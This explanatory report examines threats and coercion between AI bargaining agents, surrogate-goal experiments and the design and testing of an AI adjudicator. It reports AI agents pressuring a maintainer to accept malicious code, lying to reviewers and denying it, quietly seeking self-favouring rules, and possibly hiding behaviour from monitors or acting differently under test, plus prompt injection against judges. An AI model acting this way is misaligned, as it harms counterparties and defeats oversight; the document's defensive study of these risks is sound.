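Most of these rules assume that the parties join and that the rule covers everything they can do. A supplier that can threaten sabotage has a reason not to join. If it signs up with a mediator that fixes the disagreement point, it earns $475. If it stays out and threatens the retailer, it earns $550 when the retailer gives in and $100 when the retailer refuses and it carries out the threat. Let *q* be the probability that the retailer gives in. Staying out is better for the supplier if

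*q* × $550 + (1 − *q*) × $100 > $475

which means that *q* must be above five sixths. A voluntary mechanism would therefore lose the suppliers whose threats usually work, and those are the suppliers it most needs.

The marketplace can change this calculation by refusing outsiders access to its other customers. If that access is worth more than $75 a month to the supplier, joining is better even when the retailer is certain to give in. The retailer can also join without the supplier. If the mediator then refuses threats on the retailer's behalf and the retailer can't withdraw, *q* is zero and the supplier gains nothing by threatening it from outside.

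A supplier could also join, trade at the official price, and make its threat through another channel. The retailer would then have to rely on its own agent's policy.

### Never giving in

An agent could refuse every demand made under threat. A tendency to refuse becomes a commitment only if the threatener knows about it and believes it will last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely gave in during the scheduling experiment, but an attacker that didn't know this would have threatened it anyway.

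Commitment becomes dangerous when the threatener can commit too. The table shows what the supplier and the retailer earn when one or both have committed.

| | Retailer's agent can give in | Retailer's agent has committed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier makes no threat | $475 and $325 | $475 and $325 |
| Supplier has committed to sabotage unless it gets $1.35 | $550 and $250 | $100 and −$200 |

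If both commit, they end up in the bottom right corner and together lose $900 a month compared with an agreement. A threat costs the retailer $75 if its agent can give in and $525 if it can't. The commitment is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of such a threat by more than six sevenths, for example from 35% to below 5%.

The commitment will probably deter a supplier that sees it before setting up its automatic sabotage, but it won't stop one that has already set up the sabotage or that never checks for a commitment.

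*A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how AI agents might manoeuvre before bargaining begins. Each can commit to some limit on what it will do, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend longer preparing. If one agent is still working out a sophisticated policy, the other may rush to commit to a high demand, hoping to influence the first agent. The slower agent could close its channel to show that such a commitment can't affect it. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because the other agent might do the same, and both would then lock in their demands without knowing whether these were compatible.

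Software can also make conditional commitments that people would find hard to prove. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other agent would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. This policy doesn't have to concede to whoever commits first. But two agents that each insist on 60% will still fail to agree, however sophisticated their programs are. DiGiovanni's model allows for such failures because it doesn't assume that agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or that they reach an equilibrium.

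A softer policy makes threats unprofitable without always refusing them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an agent should accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. In the example, the retailer's agent would agree to pay $1.35 with a probability slightly below five in six. The supplier would then average just under $475, so it would gain nothing by threatening.

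When a supplier does threaten, the retailer now averages about $175, compared with −$200 if it always refuses. This is $150 less than it would get without a threat, so the policy is worthwhile if it reduces threats by more than half. Always refusing would have to reduce them by more than six sevenths. The agent must make only one random choice per negotiation, because otherwise the supplier could repeat the demand until the agent accepted. The agent also needs a good estimate of what the supplier would earn after a refusal.

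Both policies depend on recognising threats. If the supplier really has a buyer at $1.30, an agent that mistakes its demand for a bluff will lose the supplier.

### How a surrogate goal works

A surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless even when they are carried out. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Maxime Riché and colleagues, illustrates it with a company that threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about the company burning $100 of its own money as about it spending $100 on the adverts. The company can now threaten to burn the money instead, which is equally likely to work and costs the same to carry out. But if Bob's agent refuses, the company burns its own money and Bob loses nothing.

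For the sabotage threat, the retailer could tell its agent to treat the supplier burning $50 as if the supplier had spent that $50 on false orders.

| What happens after the threat | Supplier earns | Retailer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent gives in to either threat | $550 | $250 |
| Agent refuses and the supplier sends false orders | $100 | −$200 |
| Agent refuses and the supplier burns $50 | $100 | $0 |

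Suppose the agent gives in 90% of the time. The supplier earns $505 on average with either threat. The retailer earns $205 on average if the supplier threatens sabotage and $225 if it threatens to burn money. Without any threat, the retailer would earn $325, so the surrogate goal prevents $20 of the $120 loss. The rest of the loss comes mainly from the higher price, which the surrogate goal does not reverse.

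The surrogate goal helps much more when the threatened harm is large or when both sides have committed. If the false orders would cost the retailer $5,000 instead of $200, and its agent still gave in 90% of the time, the surrogate goal would save it $500 a month on average. When both sides have committed, the surrogate goal would turn the worst result in the commitment table from a $200 loss into an ordinary failure to trade.

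Surrogate goals have an advantage over a commitment to refuse because the threatener loses nothing. The supplier therefore has no reason to ignore the surrogate goal or rush to commit before the retailer adopts it. The retailer also doesn't need to estimate how likely a threat is, which it would have to do if it offered the supplier a fixed sum not to make threats.

However, the supplier has no reason to prefer the harmless threat either. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the retailer's agent could give in slightly less often to ordinary threats, so that threatening to burn money becomes the supplier's better option. But a supplier that doesn't understand the arrangement might then make an ordinary threat and meet more resistance than the retailer intended.

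The supplier must also believe that the agent cares about the burned money. It has good reason to doubt this, because once the harmless threat exists, the retailer would do better if its agent quietly ignored it. Suppliers who suspect this will go back to threatening sabotage. The retailer might reassure them by showing them the agent's code or a signed proof of which program it runs.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

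Oesterheld and colleagues appear to have run the first experiment on surrogate goals in language models. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. Each scenario contains an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in an online directory.

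The experiment used old models, namely GPT-3.5, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus. The paper dates from April 2026, but the fine-tuning was done in April 2024. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The prompt therefore included instructions to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The experiment shows whether a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but not how these models would respond to threats without such instructions.

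The experiment compared three main ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explains the surrogate goal and tells the model to adopt it.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer a threat to burn money as it would have answered the ordinary threat. For this method, 69 scenarios served as training data and the other 32 as the test. The researchers tried this only with GPT-3.5.
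- **Three separate steps.** One prompt asks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, another prompt translates this into the corresponding ordinary threat. A final prompt, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, asks the model to respond to the translation.

The separation matters because a model that knows nobody will get hurt may be less willing to give in. If the detection and translation are perfect, the model in the final step sees exactly what it would see in an ordinary case, so it will respond the same way.

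The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat and compared how often the model gave in before and after it received the surrogate goal. They measured the average of

(probability of giving in to the money threat with the surrogate goal − probability of giving in to the ordinary threat without it)²

A result of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. With only 20 answers, chance can make two identical policies look different. If a model gives in half the time to both threats, the squared difference between the samples will average 0.025, which looks like a gap of about 16 points. The researchers subtract an estimate of this error, so some of their results are slightly below zero.

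Fine-tuning made responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, and the three-step method was close behind. Prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models, although GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while prompting altered them. A model trained on its own answers did better than one trained on GPT-4's, perhaps because the task was to preserve the model's existing behaviour.

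### Side effects on other behaviour

A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats. It should not, for example, lead the agent to waste its principal's money trying to stop an artist from burning banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is using this as a threat, and measured how much the model's choices changed.

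| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Approximate change when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Slightly more than 5 |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5, depending on the model |

The three-step method has few side effects because it passes a scenario to the model unaltered unless the scenario contains a threat to burn money. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can also affect behavior in situations unrelated to threats.

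Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, mainly because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's scores. Prompting did make GPT-4 refuse far more often on a separate set of statements about goals and attitudes. On a test of truthfulness, only prompting lowered the scores, and only for some models.

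These results favour the three-step method for an agent that has other work to do. Newer models follow complicated instructions better, so a prompt might now be enough. This needs a new test, because they may also infer more quickly that they can safely refuse.

The models in the experiment could only give in or refuse, while a real agent can make a counteroffer, call the police or look for another supplier. Each response to an ordinary threat would need an equivalent for the harmless one. Threats that affect a third party are also harder to match with a harmless equivalent. No live opponent chose which threat to make, so the experiment doesn't show whether opponents would switch to threats to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

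### Surrogate goals and claims of duress

A surrogate goal could make a coerced agreement harder to cancel. If the supplier gets $1.35 by threatening sabotage, the retailer has a good claim of duress, because sabotage is unlawful and would cost the retailer $200 a month. The claim is weaker if the supplier gets the same price by threatening to burn its own money, which it has a right to do. The retailer would also struggle to show that it had no reasonable alternative, since it would have lost only the trade by refusing.

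Elhauge's test would still catch this threat, because the supplier would not have burned the money if threats had been impossible. But a court that looked only at rights would probably let the price stand. Suppliers that worry about fines might then make more threats, since harmless threats would work just as well and carry less legal risk.

A marketplace could prevent this by letting principals register their surrogate goals and treating a threat against a registered goal as the threat it replaces. The supplier's threat to burn $50 would then count as a threat of sabotage, and the retailer could cancel the higher price. Without such a rule, a principal has to weigh the two protections. A surrogate goal is more useful when the threatened harm would be severe or irreversible, such as the publication of a trade secret. When the harm is small and an adjudicator can quickly restore the old price,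 the retailer may do better to leave its agent's goals alone and rely on its claim of duress.

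## What a trustworthy adjudicator agent needs

The remedies and fines described so far assume an adjudicator that rules correctly. An AI adjudicator would read submissions from two firms that each want a favorable ruling, and a ruling on the supplier's price increase is worth $400 a month to either firm. Misleading the adjudicator could therefore be as profitable as making a threat.

The table lists seven requirements, each with a sign of failure and a test. The tests are proposals, since no published work appears to have run all of them on an adjudicator of coercion claims.

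| Requirement | What failure looks like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from both parties | It favours large firms, or agents that run on its own model | Swap the parties' names, sizes and models, and compare the rulings |
| Resistance to threats | A threat against it changes the ruling in either direction | Rule on the same case with and without the threat |
| Resistance to false evidence | It repeats an unsupported claim as a fact | Plant claims that the record contradicts or doesn't mention |
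| Consistent rulings | The ruling depends on order or formatting | Present the same case in another order and layout |
| Limited powers | Somebody who fools it can take any amount of money | Ask it for remedies that it has no authority to grant |
| Reasons that people can check | It cites messages that don't exist, or reasons that made no difference | Look up each citation, then change the cited fact and rule again |
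| Appeal to a human | The human signs whatever the model drafts | Mix drafts with deliberate errors into the human's cases |

### Threats against the adjudicator

A party with a weak case might threaten to report the adjudicator for misconduct, move its trade to another marketplace or campaign for a different model. AI agents have already pressured gatekeepers outside simulations. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code during a cybersecurity test.

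The reviewers in Smith and colleagues' experiments had a similar job, and they named the coercion in 80% of their rejections after a threat. An adjudicator could also overreact to a threat. In 13% of its rejections after a threat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. This did no harm in the experiment, because the reviewers were supposed to reject the requests anyway. But if an adjudicator ruled against whoever threatened it, the retailer could win by forging a threat in the supplier's name. A threat against the adjudicator should therefore leave the ruling unchanged and lead to a separate penalty once a signature proves who sent it.

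The marketplace can also remove most of the parties' leverage over the adjudicator. Parties shouldn't be able to rate the adjudicator or get it suspended by filing a report, and they shouldn't know which model will hear their case until somebody has filed a complaint.

### False evidence

Recognising threats gives little protection against lies. In the same experiments, false claims swayed the reviewers far more than threats did. An adjudicator could therefore pass every test that uses open threats and still rule for whichever side lies more convincingly.

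When Smith and colleagues told the attacker to deceive, reviewers approved in 43% of the runs with a false claim and 27% of those without one. The gap was wide in the privacy review (48% against 16%) but small in the code review (48% against 44%). The attackers chose when to lie, so these gaps don't exactly measure the effect of lying.

The code review also shows why catching false statements isn't enough. Most of the approvals without a detected lie rested partly on claims the attacker had no way of knowing were true, such as which traffic a load balancer (a program that spreads requests across servers) lets through. The reviewers repeated these claims as facts. The graders didn't count them as false because nothing in the project's documents confirmed or contradicted them.

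Asking the supplier's agent whether it had told the truth wouldn't help much. When Smith and colleagues asked their attackers this after each run, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged all of its false claims, but Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged only 18%.

The adjudicator should instead take its facts from the record of the negotiation and not from the parties' accounts. It could work like this:

1. One model reads the submissions and lists every factual claim that could affect the ruling.
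2. An ordinary program looks up whatever it can, such as the contract's end date, the time stamps and the tool logs.
3. The program labels each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unsupported.
4. Another model applies the marketplace's rules to the confirmed facts, without reading the submissions.

Suppose the supplier claims that its contract had expired, that it had a buyer at $1.30, and that the retailer had two other sources. The record contains a contract with six months left and a sealed statement that the supplier's best other offer was $0.95, but nothing about the retailer's other sources. The adjudicator rejects the first two claims and disregards the third unless the supplier proves it.

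The record also needs evidence from outsiders. Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice liars by giving the models reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The models got no warning, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's decisions stayed about 85% accurate, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic's benchmark strategy stops trusting a source once two others contradict it. An adjudicator that hears only from the supplier and the retailer can't do this, because when they contradict each other it can't tell which one is wrong. A carrier's log or the host's records could provide the evidence to decide.

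A strict rule against unsupported claims would also defeat a retailer whose supplier threatened it by phone. Anthropic points out that courts "discount interested testimony but protect a lone witness". A human should therefore hear any unsupported claim that would decide the case and question the people involved.

### Biases in language-model judges

Researchers have long used language models to grade other models' answers and have documented many of the resulting errors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that such judges are fallible measuring instruments rather than neutral arbiters. These studies mostly have models compare answers or summaries, so their figures are only a rough guide to how a model would rule on a complaint.

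The order in which a judge model sees two answers can decide its verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Yet *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls this bias negligible in the five models it tested, with bias scores of at most 0.04. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports bias scores from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

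The models and tasks differ, but part of the disagreement may also come from how researchers measure the bias. *Reliability without Validity* measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half, which lets opposite errors cancel out. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. In 12 pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, and in another 12 whichever comes second. Its score is zero, although its verdict depends on the order in 24 of the 100 pairs. An opposite error in another case doesn't help a retailer that lost because its complaint came second. The adjudicator should therefore rule on each case twice, once with each side's submission first, and refer the case to a human if the rulings differ.

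Formatting seems to matter more. *Judging the Judges* compared identical content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Converting every submission to the same plain layout would remove this advantage, but not the advantage of a confident tone.

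Models may also favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names barely helped, so the judges probably respond to something in the answers themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found a preference for related models in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.

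However, *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family. Such favouritism is also hard to measure, since a judge may prefer that family's answers because they are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. Still, the marketplace can easily avoid the risk by picking an adjudicator from a family that neither side uses, because the record already contains both agents' model versions.

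Finally, a submission can contain hidden instructions to the model that reads it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Anderson notes that since at least 2024, researchers have studied injections that spread from agent to agent. An adjudicator is an obvious target because it has to read whatever both sides send. Using one model to read the submissions and another to make the ruling limits the damage, because the model that reads them can't decide anything. A hidden instruction could still distort the list of claims the first model produces, so each side should check the list before the ruling.

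### One judge or several

A majority vote of three judges should be wrong less often than a single judge if the three make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong in 10% of cases. The table compares judges whose errors are independent with judges who share half their errors, so that the same 5% of cases mislead all three.

| | Majority is wrong | Judges disagree | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
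| Independent errors | 2.8% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Half of the errors shared | 5.8% | 14% | 5.0% |

If a human corrected every split decision, only unanimous errors would remain. The independent judges would still get one ruling in 1,000 wrong, and the others one in 20.

Copies of one model probably share many errors. When Anthropic asked 30 agents running on the same model to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name for a code branch. Anthropic warns that if one agent makes a bad decision, many other copies are likely to make it too. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch, which he says is still unusual. Models from different developers may also share errors, so a marketplace should measure how often its judges fail on the same cases.

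A model's general reputation is a poor reason to put it on the panel. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of only two models to stay in the top three on all three benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*. But as a lone judge in *CAREBench*, it was the least stable of the three models and agreed least with human annotators. Weighting the three judges unequally raised the panel's agreement with people only slightly, from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.55.

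Each judge should also get the complete record and commit to a ruling before it talks to the other judges or sees their rulings. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among groups of four agents so that the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

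If three judges each hear a case twice, once with each party's side presented first, they have to make six rulings. For a $400 dispute, a marketplace might start with one judge and add two more, from different model families, only if the loser objects.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The closest existing system drafts rulings for a human to finish. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction cases with only documentary evidence (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025), which calls it the first AI tool from a major arbitration body to write awards.

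The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the tool, and the claimant pays $2,500.
2. They submit their arguments and evidence, and neither the AI nor the human may consider anything else.
3. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties comment on the summaries.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's list.
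5. The AI drafts an award, which the human can approve, edit or rewrite before signing it.

Several of these features would suit an adjudicator of coercion claims. The parties can correct a bad summary, and the draft refers to specific parts of the record, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. But the parties never see the draft or the AI's analysis of the main issues, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page. Once the human has signed, they can ask only for corrections to clerical, typographical or calculation errors, so they can catch a misreading of their evidence but not a bad inference from it.

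The chosen cases also avoid much of what makes coercion hard to judge. They have no witnesses, so the tool doesn't have to decide whom to believe. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how the tool will handle credibility. But a duress claim can depend on whether the supplier honestly believed it was entitled to more money. The association has also not reported testing the tool against parties that threaten it or forge evidence. Disputes between AI agents do suit a documents-only procedure in one way, because the agents put almost everything in writing.

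The association advertises early results of 20% to 25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%, but the tool had not issued any awards as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel. Speed and savings would not show that its decisions are accurate. The association expects to move into consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Those disputes would be a much better test, because one side often has far more power than the other.

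### Human review that is more than a signature

A human's signature doesn't prove that a human made the decision. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec cancelled an award because its human arbitrator had relied on cases and legal writings that an AI had invented. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports the court's finding that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The ruling doesn't ban the use of AI, and according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the award might have survived if he had checked the sources or they had been unimportant to his reasoning.

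California has gone further with a law, signed on 30 September 2026, that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the American Arbitration Association as an opponent of the bill. Before the bill passed, the law firm Reed Smith concluded that arbitrations based in California would be unable to use the AI Arbitrator. The association maintains that only the human decides, but its rules have the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which is hard to reconcile with the new law. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks a complete ban could conflict with federal law.

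The safest arrangement for a marketplace is probably to make the AI's ruling provisional. The AI could hold the disputed $400 in escrow and propose a result, and a human would issue the final decision if either party objected. The marketplace should write this appeal into its rules, because American courts will rarely provide one. Horton says courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that an invented citation would overturn an award.

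Narrow powers also suit provisional rulings. The AI could extend an escrow hold, temporarily restore the last undisputed price and return disputed money that the marketplace already holds. Fines, suspensions and the cancellation of whole contracts would need a human. A separate program should enforce these limits, so that somebody who manipulates the model can't make it exceed them.

The adjudicator should cite a particular message or log entry for every finding, and a program should confirm that it exists. This could have exposed the invented sources in Quebec. But a genuine citation can still be a pretext, as when the code reviewer promised to ignore the organisational consequences and then approved the insecure code. A better check is to change the cited fact and see whether the decision changes. If the adjudicator cancelled the $1.40 price because the contract was in force, it should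 uphold the price when the file is changed to show that the contract has expired. If it still cancels the price, the contract wasn't the real reason.

The human reviewer needs testing too. A reviewer who reads a fluent draft first may accept it, so they could write down a provisional view of the record before opening the draft. The marketplace could also plant errors in some drafts. If a reviewer corrects only 6 of 20 planted errors, appealing to that reviewer is of little use.

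### Appointment, payment and authority

A supplier strong enough to extort a price can also insist on a friendly adjudicator. The marketplace should therefore decide how adjudicators are chosen before any bargaining starts, and apply the same terms to everyone. It could approve a pool of models and draw one at random after each complaint, so that nobody can tailor a threat or a submission to a known adjudicator. The agents shouldn't make the choice themselves, since in one case where agents settled a conflict with a tournament, one of them privately looked for rules that would favor it.

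Under the association's rules, a party can object to the human arbitrator for bias. The association then removes that person, and the AI appoints somebody else. The rules contain no similar right to object to the AI. A marketplace should add one, at least when the AI belongs to the same model family as the opponent's agent.

The marketplace may not be neutral, because it earns more in fees from a supplier with thousands of customers than from a small shop. An outside body should therefore appoint the judges and publish how often large and small firms win.

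A filing fee like the association's would make the system useless for small claims. The retailer would pay $2,500 to recover at most $2,400 over the six months left in its contract. A small charge on every agreement would work better, and the adjudicator's income wouldn't depend on who won. If one agreement in 200 led to a complaint and each ruling cost $100, a 50-cent charge would cover it.

The adjudicator also needs authority over the supplier. The AI Arbitrator requires consent from both sides, and a supplier that has just extorted $1.40 has no reason to consent. The marketplace should therefore obtain consent from each principal when its agent first registers. Even then, a court might not enforce a ruling that no human signed. Amy Schmitz, another law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, questions the status of purely automated awards under the federal arbitration statute.

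An adjudicator has no legal authority over a supplier that never agreed to the rules. It can still affect that supplier through things the marketplace controls, such as money in escrow, the register of agreements and access to other customers. If the two firms trade entirely outside the marketplace, the retailer has to go to court, where the adjudicator's findings would at most be evidence.

### An acceptance test

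Somebody independent of both the marketplace and the model's developer should test an adjudicator before it gets any power. The testers should set the error limits in advance, so that nobody who wants to use the system can decide afterwards that its errors were acceptable.

An adjudicator can be tested on matched pairs of negotiations that differ in one fact. In one pair, all the messages are identical, but the contract at $1.00 has six months left in the first negotiation and expired last week in the second. The adjudicator passes only if it cancels the new price in the first and upholds it in the second. An adjudicator that always cancels would get half of the cases right but none of the pairs. Other pairs could contrast a threat of sabotage with a refusal to sell, or a real buyer at $1.30 with an invented one.

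The adjudicator's testers stage disputes by running negotiations between agents whose instructions they wrote, so they know which agent made a threat. They can rerun a negotiation without the threat to estimate whether it changed the outcome. Some disputes should include a false complaint, a forged log or a threat outside the recorded channel. Staging disputes is better than asking people to label transcripts, because people often disagree about what counts as a threat.

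To check whether the adjudicator resists pressure, the testers repeat the same cases while one side threatens it, flatters it, swamps it with unsupported claims or hides instructions in its submission. They count every ruling that changes, including changes that hurt the side applying the pressure.

A marketplace could require that the adjudicator cancel at most 2% of hard bargains, miss at most 20% of coerced agreements and change at most 1% of its rulings under pressure. The first limit is stricter than the second because the marketplace can make up for missed threats with a moderate fine, while a wrongful cancellation takes money from an honest firm.

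Small tests can't establish such low rates. An adjudicator that makes no errors in 100 hard bargains could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would take 149 cases with no errors, or 1,000 cases with no more than 12. Comparing error rates takes even more cases. With 100 runs per condition, Smith and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of roughly 13 to 25 percentage points in a single pairing of models. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong rulings from 5% to 10% would take about 430 separate cases per condition.

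The limits should apply separately to each type of dispute and each combination of models. The effect of coercion varied so much between the privacy review and the code review that a good average could easily hide a serious weakness.

The adjudicator needs to be tested repeatedly, because the threats will change. Anderson warns that if a behaviour earns high rewards, adding a model to watch for it may only teach agents to hide it better. Suppliers' agents that profit from threats could likewise learn which ones the adjudicator misses. The testers should therefore keep their cases secret, add new ones based on real failures and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. They could also hide test cases among real complaints, in case the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

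For the first few months, the adjudicator could issue only advisory rulings, which the American Arbitration Association's rules already allow. Human arbitrators would decide the same complaints without seeing those rulings, and the marketplace would investigate every disagreement before it let the adjudicator hold money.
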